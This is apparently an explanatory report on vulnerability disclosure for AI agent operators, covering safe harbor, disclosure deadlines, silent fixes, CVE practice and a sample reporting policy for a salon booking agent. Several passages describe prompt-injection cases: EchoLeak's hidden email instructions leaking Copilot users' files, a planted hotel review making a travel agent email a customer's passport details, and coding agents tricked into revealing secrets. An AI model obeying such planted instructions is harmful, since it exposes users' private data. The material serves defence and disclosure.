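The policy should give a date after which the reporter is free to publish. The agencies tell suppliers to avoid non-disclosure agreements that block publication altogether, and CISA's order lets federal agencies ask reporters only for a reasonable, limited time to respond. The operator should credit the reporter in its own notice, if the reporter agrees, and publish the notice where anyone can read it without paying or logging in.

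### What safe harbor can promise

In the agencies' sample safe harbor wording, the supplier treats research that follows the policy as authorised, promises not to take legal action over it, and agrees to make the authorisation known if someone else takes such action.

The first part matters most because the main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act depend on access without authorisation. An operator that gives permission in advance removes a central element of the offence, at least for the systems it controls. If it only promised not to sue, the access would still be unauthorised, and a prosecutor could still pursue the case. The agencies also name the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. US security researchers have an exemption from it, but the Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every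 three years, and the latest round opened in 2026.

An operator can waive only its own rights. Its payment company, its cloud host and the developer of its model could still take action if a test reached their systems, and customers whose details a tester saw keep whatever claims they have. Prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges, though written permission is strong evidence in the tester's favor.

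In the United States, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, someone who shows that a hiring agent marks down older applicants may not have found a security flaw.

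### Account bans

Many AI researchers have more reason to worry about losing an account than about a lawsuit. Terms of service prohibit the harmful outputs that safety testers try to produce, and a company can enforce those terms in seconds by suspending an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that fear of suspension or legal reprisal deterred independent testing. They acknowledged that some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but thought these a poor substitute because they had little funding and the companies had too much influence over them.

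*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, asks major AI developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research in the public interest that followed established disclosure practice. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close the researcher's account. Both would cover research on every kind of output that the company's terms forbid. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, and that AI companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

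A tester and a would-be poisoner may type the same words, and the company's filters can't detect motives. Anyone the company catches could claim to be doing research. Registering test accounts beforehand would partly solve this, as would letting banned users appeal to a human, but neither helps a customer who finds a flaw by accident without having registered. A small operator has an easier problem than the large developers because its agent has fewer dangerous abilities and the operator can exempt a few test accounts by hand.

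Longpre and other researchers repeated the call in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They also asked for a standard flaw report and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists that paper among the recommendations behind its wording for AI.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026) announced in January a ready-made safe harbor for AI research that its customers can add to their programmes. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith testers, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system. The company also grants a limited waiver of any terms of service that would restrict the research, and if someone else sues, it will confirm that the research was in good faith.

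HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good faith more broadly than its older, ordinary safe harbor for security research. The older text protects people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The AI statement drops "solely" and adds unintended outcomes to what a person may investigate. That should help someone who was using an agent for an ordinary purpose and followed up on something odd, and it covers problems such as bias that involve no attacker. Holding back findings until the company pays still counts against a researcher, as does copying the system to build a competitor.

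HackerOne also says companies should apply its safe harbors whether or not the researcher has accepted a set of terms, and should not withdraw the protection afterwards. Nor should the company alone decide what counts as good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. However, HackerOne names no arbitrator, so in a dispute the researcher still depends on the company's restraint.

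The statement covers only part of the 2024 proposal. Lifting the terms of service arguably removes the grounds for a ban, but the statement doesn't mention suspension, and an automatic filter may close an account long before anyone reads a report. HackerOne turns on its ordinary safe harbor for every new programme, but a company has to select the AI version itself, and only HackerOne's staff can then turn it off.

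### The stalled reform in Britain

The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and has no general defence for good-faith research. In January 2025 a minister rejected amendments that would have created one, arguing that criminals could use it as a loophole. The government changed its position that December, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence. The King's Speech of May 2026 put the reform in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The bill was still unpublished in July, and in December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* still described it as future legislation.

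The planned defence would do little for people who test agents. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed by officials, who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop on finding a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. The defence would apply only to British nationals with a professional accreditation that about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4% of the workforce. They would have to do the tests personally, and the plans don't address testing by AI tools. Coaxing a booking agent into revealing a stranger's phone number is not scanning, so even accredited researchers would have no protection for it.

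Ministers worry that a broad legal defence for security testers would shelter criminals. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have looser rules and have reported no trouble prosecuting hackers. The groups have an interest in the outcome, but their claim would be easy to refute if it were false. For now, testers in Britain rely almost entirely on the operator's written permission, so a British operator that leaves safe harbor out of its policy denies them the main protection available.

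### A one-page policy for a booking agent

Suppose three people run an agent that takes bookings for forty hair salons. It reads each salon's diary, takes deposits, texts reminders and remembers what customers like. They rent the model from a large developer and use an outside payment company. A complete policy could read as follows, with the reason for each line beside it.

| Policy | Reason |
|---|---|
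| Reporting a problem with our booking agent. Issued 5 December 2026. | CISA requires a date on federal policies. It lets a tester show which promises applied at the time. |
| Anyone can report a problem. You can stay anonymous, and if you do, we won't use our logs to identify you. | The firm's customers are its likeliest reporters. |
| Write to security@ our domain name. One of the three of us will read it. Our agent won't. | An instruction quoted in a report must not reach an agent that can act on it. |
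| Tell us what happened, when, and the conversation number. If you can, add the words you used and how many times you tried. | The first sentence is the minimum, and the second describes a better report. |
| We want to know if anyone got data, money or a booking that they had no right to, by any method. Tell us here too if the agent was unfair or gave dangerous advice. For a single odd answer, use the feedback button. | The reporter doesn't need to know the technical name of the attack. |
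| Please test in our two demonstration salons. Accounts are free, the customers are invented and the payments aren't real. | A vulnerability that lets one salon's customer into another salon's diary is among the worst possible, and nobody can test for it with one salon. |
| You may send 300 messages a day. You may use AI tools, but you are responsible for what they do. | This allows a fair test of unreliable attacks and caps the model bill. |
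| Put test instructions only in the demonstration salons, keep them harmless and tell us where they are. | The firm can remove whatever the tester forgets. |
| If you see a real person's details, stop. Don't look for more or share them with anyone, including another AI service. Delete your copy when we confirm that we have your report. | The salons' customers never agreed to take part in a test. |
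| Don't deceive our staff, the salons or their customers. Don't overload the service or attack our suppliers. | The first sentence leaves out the agent on purpose. |
| Never try to get material that is illegal to possess. If it appears, don't save or send it. Give us the time and conversation number, and tell the police. | The firm cannot give permission for this. |
| We authorise any testing that honestly tries to follow this policy, even where our terms of service forbid it. | The permission changes the legal position, and "honestly tries" protects people who make small mistakes. |
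| We won't sue you, report you to the police or close your account over it. | The last promise is the technical safe harbor. |
| If someone else takes action against you, we will confirm in writing that you had our permission. We can't give permission for our suppliers, our customers or the authorities. | A tester who knows the limits can stay inside them. |
| One of us will reply within three working days, and then write at least every two weeks until we have fixed the problem or explained why we won't. | The firm controls when it writes, but not always when it can finish a fix. |
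| We may have to tell our suppliers. We'll leave out your name unless you agree. | The fault may lie in a supplier's software. |
| Please give us 30 days before you publish. After that, publish what you like except people's personal details. | The firm runs the service and can install most fixes itself. |
| If the problem put customers at risk, we'll tell them and post a notice on this page, with your name if you want. We can't pay for reports. | CISA suggests that agencies say plainly that they don't pay. |

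The policy runs to about 400 words. CISA tells federal agencies to write theirs in plain language and an inviting tone, which may be easier for a firm without staff lawyers than for a large company. The agencies still recommend legal advice on the safe harbor, and this firm has two things to ask a lawyer about. Its contracts with the salons may restrict whom it can give access to their customers' data. Its agreement with the model's developer also matters because testers' hostile messages reach the developer under the firm's account. The developer could mistake the firm for an abuser and cut it off, which would stop forty salons from taking bookings. The firm should ask about this before it opens the demonstration salons.

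The three-day promise is the one the firm is most likely to break, probably the first time the person who reads the inbox goes on holiday, so two people should receive the mail.

### A marketplace that promises very little

Agoragentic's security page covers many of the same points. It describes a useful report, limits testing to accounts and wallets that the tester owns or has permission to test, and tells people to stop if they find someone else's data or funds. It also warns them not to email passwords or private keys. The booking firm's policy should probably include the same warning. The page asks reporters to withhold the details of an attack until a fix or an agreed date, but adds that this is "not an indefinite gag" and invites them to name a date if progress stalls. By contrast, about half of the policies in the Edinburgh study had no section on publishing.

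According to the page, the company also offers no safe harbor, legal authorisation, bounty or dedicated security address. Reports go to the general support address. It won't promise a response time until it has approved "an accountable security owner", which suggests that nobody had that job when the company wrote the page.

Agoragentic asks reporters for the least invasive proof that demonstrates a problem, but elsewhere on the page it declines to authorise the testing that would produce that proof. A careful reporter would do only what any user can do in their own account and report what they noticed, while others might go further without realising that they had no protection.

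Agoragentic's honest list of gaps is more useful than the silence of the 96 vendors with no channel. Promising a response time and not keeping it would be worse than promising none, because reporters would wait for a reply. The company is also right that it can't speak for the sellers, blockchains and model providers it depends on. But it could still authorise people to test their own accounts on its own servers, which it already encourages on its page. Committing to a response time is harder, because someone has to be available to meet it.

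## When to publish, and whether a fix should be announced

The three people who run the salon booking agent ask reporters to wait 30 days before publishing. In return, the firm can't change the publication date on its own. Every disclosure deadline is a similar bargain. AI tools have made the usual terms harder to keep, because they find vulnerabilities much faster than people can fix them.

### What a deadline does to each side

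Fixing a vulnerability costs the vendor money now, while the harm from leaving it alone falls mostly on users who don't know about it. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep putting off the fix for more pressing work. A fixed publication date gives it a reason to act, because customers will learn on that day if it has done nothing. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline set by Google's Project Zero for 97.7% of the vulnerabilities it sent them. The deadline is probably not the only reason, since vendors also take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

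The threat of publication only works if the reporter carries it out, even when that may harm users. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute in which Google kept strictly to its 90-day deadline and published a vulnerability in a Microsoft product. Google's Project Zero later softened the rule. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor whose fix was nearly ready could ask for 14 more days, and users had 30 days to install a fix before Project Zero published the details.

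A negotiated period suits unusually hard repairs. But the vendor knows how hard the repair is and the reporter usually doesn't, so the reporter has to trust the vendor's estimate or dispute it. With no period at all, the reporter depends on the vendor's goodwill, and the vendor can only guess when the reporter will publish.

### Four sets of terms

OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing the bugs it finds in other companies' software because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the bug, if the vendor doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act, or if the public interest requires it. These exceptions cover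 almost any stalled case, but they don't give the vendor a date to plan around.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets disclosure deadlines and lists the reasons for moving them. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that Project Zero also used to move its deadlines but has almost stopped doing so. The table compares both policies with Transluce's, which sets a 60-day limit for what Transluce classes as security vulnerabilities.

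| Reporter | Time before publication | Extra time | After a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rarely, for hardware | No further wait |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days if the vendor is making progress, more in exceptional cases | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
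| OpenAI | None set | Open-ended | Usually waits for the vendor's consent |
| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | By agreement, if the developer is making an honest effort | No separate period |

Project Zero's change gives vendors more reason to fix bugs quickly. Under the old rule, a vendor that fixed a bug on day 47 saw the details published on day 77, and one that took until day 83 saw them published on day 113. Users had 30 days to install the fix either way. Now the details come out on day 90 in both cases, so the faster vendor's users get 43 days and the slower vendor's users get seven.

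Transluce's terms also allow it to give no advance warning to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that has a record of retaliating against researchers. An operator that leaves safe harbor out of its policy could therefore learn of a flaw on the same day as its clients.

Companies give researchers less freedom to publish when the vulnerabilities are in their own systems. Anthropic has asked researchers who find such vulnerabilities to tell nobody until it confirms in writing that they may, although it will give other vendors only 30 days for serious bugs. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix. The joint guide's warning about non-disclosure agreements applies here too, since a request for silence with no end date can have much the same effect. The booking firm's 30-day period is a better model than an open-ended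 request.

### What AI has done to the deadlines

Keeping a vulnerability secret while the vendor works on a fix only protects users if nobody else finds it. Suppose someone else has a 2% chance of finding a bug each month. After three months, there is a 94% chance that it is still secret (0.98³ ≈ 0.94). If AI tools raise the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance that it is still secret falls to 80% after one month and 51% after three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These rates are invented, but Anthropic and Project Zero both base their case for shorter deadlines on this kind of reasoning.

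Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is common. The security firm VulnCheck counted 18 bugs on Anthropic's public list that open-source maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though some of those patches may have fixed the bugs by accident. Project Zero also argues that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, which is why it dropped the 30-day period that Willis (2021) had introduced to give users time to install fixes.

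Fixing vulnerabilities hasn't sped up to match the pace of finding them. In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners began Project Glasswing, using a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, by the model's own estimate. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical in severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, saying they needed more time to design patches.

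According to a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew that maintainers had patched 97 of them. By 2 November, those figures had risen to 5,087 and 629 on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. The true gap is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms, and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

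A 30-day deadline can be too short when several reports arrive together, even though Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. A maintainer who needs two weeks for each bug, and works on one at a time, can fix two in 30 days and six in 90. With ten reports, eight go public unfixed under a 30-day deadline and four under a 90-day one. The average also leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed yet, and those are probably harder to fix.

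Vendors raised a related objection when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones, and that some vendors would give up. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, thought the vendors' objection fair but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

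The two sides disagree mainly about whether vendors can respond to the pressure. A shorter deadline protects users if it makes vendors fix bugs faster, but if vendors are already working as fast as they can, the only effect is that more bugs become public before they are fixed. Large companies with paid engineers and AI tools can probably speed up, while volunteer projects probably can't. Anthropic tries to allow for this by agreeing a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and by suggesting a patch where it can. According to *Policy Pulse*, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also backed Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects.

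Anthropic also gives maintainers less time to fix serious bugs than minor ones. Project Zero refuses to do this because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. That is true, but severity does affect how much damage they can do with it. Anthropic's policy at least gives a maintainer with a long queue a reason to fix the worst bugs first.

Anthropic has struggled to keep to its own disclosure deadlines. A few weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that were already overdue. The extension was kind to maintainers, but vendors who saw it have less reason to believe the next deadline.

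### Publishing at once, or publishing a little

Some maintainers would rather have no secrecy at all. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (oss-sec mailing list, 2026), Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any bug found with a language model, and to stop handling such bugs in private. A coordinator writing on the Openwall list added practical reasons. The flood of reports was causing accidental leaks, developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to save time, and a public report could attract help from the whole community.

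Publishing reports on arrival can discourage people from reporting. One reporter on the oss-sec mailing list had sent a bug to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, which made it public. The reporter considered this negligent and would not have reported the bug if they had known. A project that intends to publish reports on arrival should say so at the top of its policy.

Project Zero has tried something in between. Within a week of reporting a bug, it announces which product is affected but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). Companies that depend on the product can then prepare for a fix. Attackers also learn which product to search with their tools, and that helps them more now than it did in 2025.

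The choice is simpler for an agent operator, because most of these arguments concern software that other people have to install. An operator can usually change its own service in a day, so 30 days is enough for most reports. Waiting longer won't help with weaknesses that have no complete fix, such as prompt injection. For these, the operator should at least have limited what the agent can reach and told clients what risk remains by the deadline.

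### OpenAI's five stages and the PHP leak

A 30-day deadline would have worked badly for the most serious case of 2026, a weakness in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that on 11 August researchers from the security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, found a way to exploit the weakness. The fix needed major changes to PHP's engine and was released on 21 October, 71 days later. A 30-day deadline counted from 11 August would have passed on 10 September, 41 days before the release.

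OpenAI drew a general plan from the experience. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages, which are meant for critical vulnerabilities that affect many products at once:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix. They also set AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect many others get a head start, such as hosting companies and makers of web filters.
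3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. The maintainers release the patch, and the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on how many people each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI has left open how long the secrecy should last.

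Each stage protects more people and makes a leak more likely. If every organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not at about 70 organisations. For PHP, details reached a public forum on 20 October, and the PHP Foundation released the patch a day early. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the leakers, a self-employed consultant, had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard the same from someone else. According to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*, Amazon had seen someone try the attack on one of its decoy systems four days before the release, but analysts had found no successful attacks by the day after the release.

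*TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the internet company Akamai, blames ambition as well as confusion. It criticises security firms and researchers who knew the secret and then raced to publish first. Akamai competes with these firms, but its complaint is plausible because the firm that publishes first gets attention while other firms' customers bear the risk.

Small operators are unlikely to be told about a flaw before it becomes public. The booking firm would have learned of the PHP flaw from the news, at the same time as the attackers. It can still prepare by keeping a list of the software its agent depends on and making sure someone can install an urgent patch the same day.

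### Silent fixes

A silent fix is a repair that a vendor makes without telling users what was wrong. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. By May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the serious bugs Anthropic had reported, and 65 of those had public advisories.

When people install the software themselves, an unannounced fix mostly helps attackers. Users don't know that the update is urgent, while attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated workflows. He told Help Net Security that his team learned from each of Anthropic's patches where to look next.

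Hosted services are different because outsiders never see the patch, which makes staying silent about a fix less dangerous but also easier to get away with. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Hacktron AI broke in through the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. They obtained login tokens that also worked for ChatGPT and GitHub, and reached one employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities after the researchers reported them. If criminals had broken in first, fixing the forum would not by itself have cancelled any tokens they had taken.

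A client may still have work to do after the vendor fixes a flaw. It may need to replace passwords and access keys that the agent could read, search its own records for misuse, or decide whether privacy law requires it to notify anyone. A company that relied on a control, as Amazon Quick's customers relied on the block on chat agents, may need to find out what its staff did while the control was broken. To do any of this, the client needs to know what was wrong and between which dates.

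### CVE identifiers and EchoLeak

CVE identifiers were developed for software that people install. They let an administrator match an advisory to the versions on the company's machines, but a hosted service has no version for the customer to check. The CVE programme still allows identifiers for hosted services, and a record can be tagged to show that the vulnerability exists only in a hosted service. Under the rules that took effect in August 2024, a vendor that issues its own identifiers is advised, but not required, to assign one if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act or assess their risk.

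Microsoft used that discretion to publish EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to leak information from the user's files, without the user clicking anything. It reported the vulnerability in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it knew of none who had been affected.

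AWS also said that Amazon Quick customers didn't need to do anything, but it issued no notice. The Quick flaw let employees use a tool their company had blocked, while EchoLeak let an outsider steal data. Still, EchoLeak shows that a vendor can give a hosted AI vulnerability a number and a public record even when there is nothing to install. A Copilot customer can look up the number, ask Microsoft about it and raise it at the next contract renewal, but still has to take Microsoft's word that nobody exploited the flaw.

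### Coding agents that got bounties without numbers

Customers often run coding agents in workflows they set up themselves, so a vendor's fix may not reach everyone. Aonan Guan tricked three vendors' agents into revealing secrets. All three vendors paid for the reports but reportedly did not assign them CVE identifiers. The vendors' records differ from one another when other reports are included.

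- **Google** published an advisory that covered Meged's finding in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0, and Google called the change an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged thought the name was right because it described a problem with the design. So Google has announced at least one vulnerability of this kind, even if it reportedly gave Guan's no number.
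- **Anthropic** paid Meged for each round of findings. He thought the company treated him well and that its fixes were competent. His objection was that paying for each bypass separately implies that the matter is closed, when the same weakness keeps reappearing in a new place.
- **GitHub**, which Microsoft owns, paid Guan for a report about its Copilot agent.

Customers need a public notice that names the affected versions, but it doesn't need a CVE identifier. Google's advisory has a number from GitHub's own advisory system, and Anthropic's dashboard lists 503 GitHub advisories and 230 CVE records. A team that has pinned its workflow to an old version of an agent could keep running the vulnerable code for months if nobody tells it to update. Paying a bounty doesn't warn that team, because the explanation goes to the reporter.

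### The case for saying nothing

A notice is sometimes pointless because users have nothing to do, and this is one of the reasonable arguments vendors have for staying quiet. But a vendor often can't tell when that is the case, because it doesn't know which clients gave the agent access to payroll, or which ones promised their own customers that the agent could never see it.

Another argument against announcing every fix is that people ignore notices when there are too many. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, so this is a reasonable concern. But a vendor can limit alerts by listing every significant fix on a web page, where auditors and researchers can find it, and emailing only the clients who may have been affected.

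Vendors say that an agent is behaving as expected when it follows instructions in the text it reads. A vendor that takes this view should document the behaviour in plain words, so that customers understand it before they connect the agent to anything valuable.

A fourth worry is embarrassment. Vendors that publish more advisories look less secure than vendors that hide their mistakes, so an honest operator may lose business to a quiet one. This is probably the strongest practical reason for silence. One operator can't do much about it, but large clients can help by asking every supplier for its past advisories and questioning those that have none. The law covers only part of the problem. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but researchers reported most of the cases here, and there was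 no known attack.

### When an operator should publish an advisory

An operator should publish an advisory if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does anyone outside the firm need to do something, such as install an update, change a setting or replace a key?
- Did someone get data, money or an action that they had no right to, or is the operator unable to rule it out?
- Did a control that clients relied on fail to work?
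- Does a serious weakness remain after the fix?

If every answer is no, a line in a public list of changes is enough. If clients have already lost something, the operator should tell them directly and immediately, even before the fix is ready, but leave out details that would help another attacker. Otherwise it should publish when the fix is live or on the date it agreed with the reporter, whichever comes first. It should request a CVE identifier when other people run copies of the affected software, or when a flaw in a hosted service could have caused serious harm.

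| Case | Should the operator publish? |
|---|---|
| Amazon Quick answers users whom an administrator has blocked | Yes. A control failed, and administrators may want to check its use |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, with an identifier, as Microsoft did |
| A coding agent reveals keys from a customer's workflow | Yes, with an identifier, the affected versions and advice to replace the keys |
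| The booking agent shows one salon's customer another salon's diary | Yes. Both salons should also hear directly |
| A tester finds a bug in the booking firm's demonstration salons that never existed in the real service | No. A line in the list of changes will do |
| The furniture shop's agent writes a rude limerick for the person who asked for it | No |

For a hosted agent, the advisory can fit on half a page. It should say what went wrong, when the vulnerability was introduced and fixed, what someone could have reached through it, what clients should check and who found it. It should also say how the operator knows whether anyone exploited it. If the vulnerability was open for three months and the operator keeps logs for 30 days, the operator can only check the last 30 days, and the advisory should say so.

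## Who should receive a report when several parties built the agent

An operator can only write a useful advisory if it knows what went wrong. When other people built most of its agent, the operator may need their help to find out, and the reporter may not know about them.

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that recommends hotels and changes bookings. The company rents the model from one supplier and uses a framework from another. A volunteer wrote the MCP server that fetches hotel reviews and stores them in a database. The company combined these parts, connected them to its booking records and let the agent send email. Someone posts a hotel review containing a hidden instruction. When a customer asks whether the hotel is quiet, the agent reads the review, follows the instruction and emails her name, passport number and travel dates to a stranger.

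She notices because the agent mentions that it shared her booking. She knows the travel company's name but nothing about the other three parties.

### What each party could fix, and what it could deny

| Party | What it could fix | What it could plausibly say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company (operator) | Let the agent email only the customer, show it only the booking under discussion, and have a person approve anything unusual | "We didn't write any of this software." |
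| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in the text it reads, though no training is certain to work | "Every model has this weakness, and we warn people about it. We didn't give this one access to passport numbers." |
| Framework developer | Require approval by default before an agent sends data out, and mark text from tools as untrusted | "We only pass messages along. Whoever builds on our code decides what the agent may do." |
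| Volunteer | Strip invisible text from reviews and label the rest as written by strangers | "My tool fetched the review correctly, and I gave it away without any guarantee." |

The website that hosts the review is a fifth party. A reporter could easily forget it because it supplied no part of the agent, but it can delete the review before other companies' agents read it.

Each denial is partly true. If the customer wrote only to the model's developer, she might get an accurate reply about the limits of language models while the agent went on leaking passport numbers. The travel company has the weakest excuse, because it gave one agent the ability to read strangers' text, see private records and send email. Removing any one of those abilities would have stopped this attack.

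The travel company should hear first. It can switch off the agent's email within minutes, it knows which parts the agent contains, and only it can warn the customers. The others need to hear if a change on their side would protect people the travel company's fix doesn't reach. Other operators use the same framework, and some may use the volunteer's server, so the framework's maintainers and the volunteer should both get a report. The model's developer gains least, since it already knows about prompt injection, but the exact wording of the attack may help if the trick is new.

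### A weakness that its maintainers call expected

A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how these denials work in practice. When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent's software starts the server by running a command, usually from a settings file, and connects to it through a type of connection called stdio. The protocol's official software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build MCP products, run whatever command they receive.

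In April 2026 the security firm OX Security argued that this was a flaw in the protocol's foundations. Its researchers had found products that let outsiders change the command, and they used the weakness to run their own commands on six live services. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the firm asked Anthropic to add protection to the SDKs, such as a list of permitted commands, so that every product built on them would benefit. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking input. It did not object to publication. OX Security also sent more than 30 reports to individual projects.

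Many of those projects refused too. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups their reasons into three. Some said they had designed the system to let users run code. Some said they supplied only the transport layer, and that developers who used it were liable for their own products. Others said the code ran in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other users' data. The refusals came from framework developers, including LangChain, and from the makers of coding agents such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain held application developers responsible for checking the input.

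The protocol's maintainers had not hidden the risk. Cantina, another security firm, quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from notes of the maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal the project adopted, requires client software to get the user's explicit consent before it runs a command to install a local server.

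Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security firm ARMO, makes the best case for the maintainers in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). He points out that Git, npm, Jupyter and other common developer tools have run commands from files for years. Git, for example, runs any script it finds in a certain folder, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. In 2024 researchers did find a vulnerability in Git, which let a malicious project plant a script in that folder. By this reasoning, the bugs were in the products that let strangers reach the command, not in the SDK that ran it.

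That distinction is a good guide to who had to act first, but it doesn't settle whether the SDKs should make the mistake harder to commit. OX Security's list of ten numbered vulnerabilities marks three as patched and one as covered by a warning. The other six appear only as reported, so fixing products one at a time left many users exposed. But two products, Upsonic and Flowise, already had lists of permitted commands, and OX Security's researchers got past both. A simple list in the SDKs might have failed too.

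Hirschberg also concedes that developers built these tools assuming a person would look at a settings file before a program acted on it, whereas an AI agent that has read a planted instruction can now edit the file itself. He concludes that all such tools need stronger checks, and that this is a problem for the whole industry rather than for Anthropic. Both firms sell products that watch for this kind of attack, so neither is disinterested.

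The dispute gives someone in the travel customer's position a reason to tell the operator too if an upstream supplier rejects the report. When a supplier calls a behaviour expected, operators have to guard against it themselves, and they can't do that if the supplier tells only the reporter.

When people agree that something is a bug, the protocol's maintainers have a sensible way to share it. On its security page, the Model Context Protocol project asks whoever receives a report about one SDK to check whether the others have the same problem, so that the fixes can be released together. If the fault is in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A security group takes questions that don't fit any single part of the project. The maintainers who spoke at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) work for Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI,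 so a reporter who wants to change the protocol has to persuade people outside Anthropic too.

### Code that nobody maintains

Some suppliers no longer support the part that has the vulnerability. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic published sample MCP servers to show developers how the protocol worked. The security company Trend Micro found a SQL injection vulnerability in one that connected agents to SQLite, a simple database. This kind of vulnerability lets some of the text a program receives run as commands on its database.

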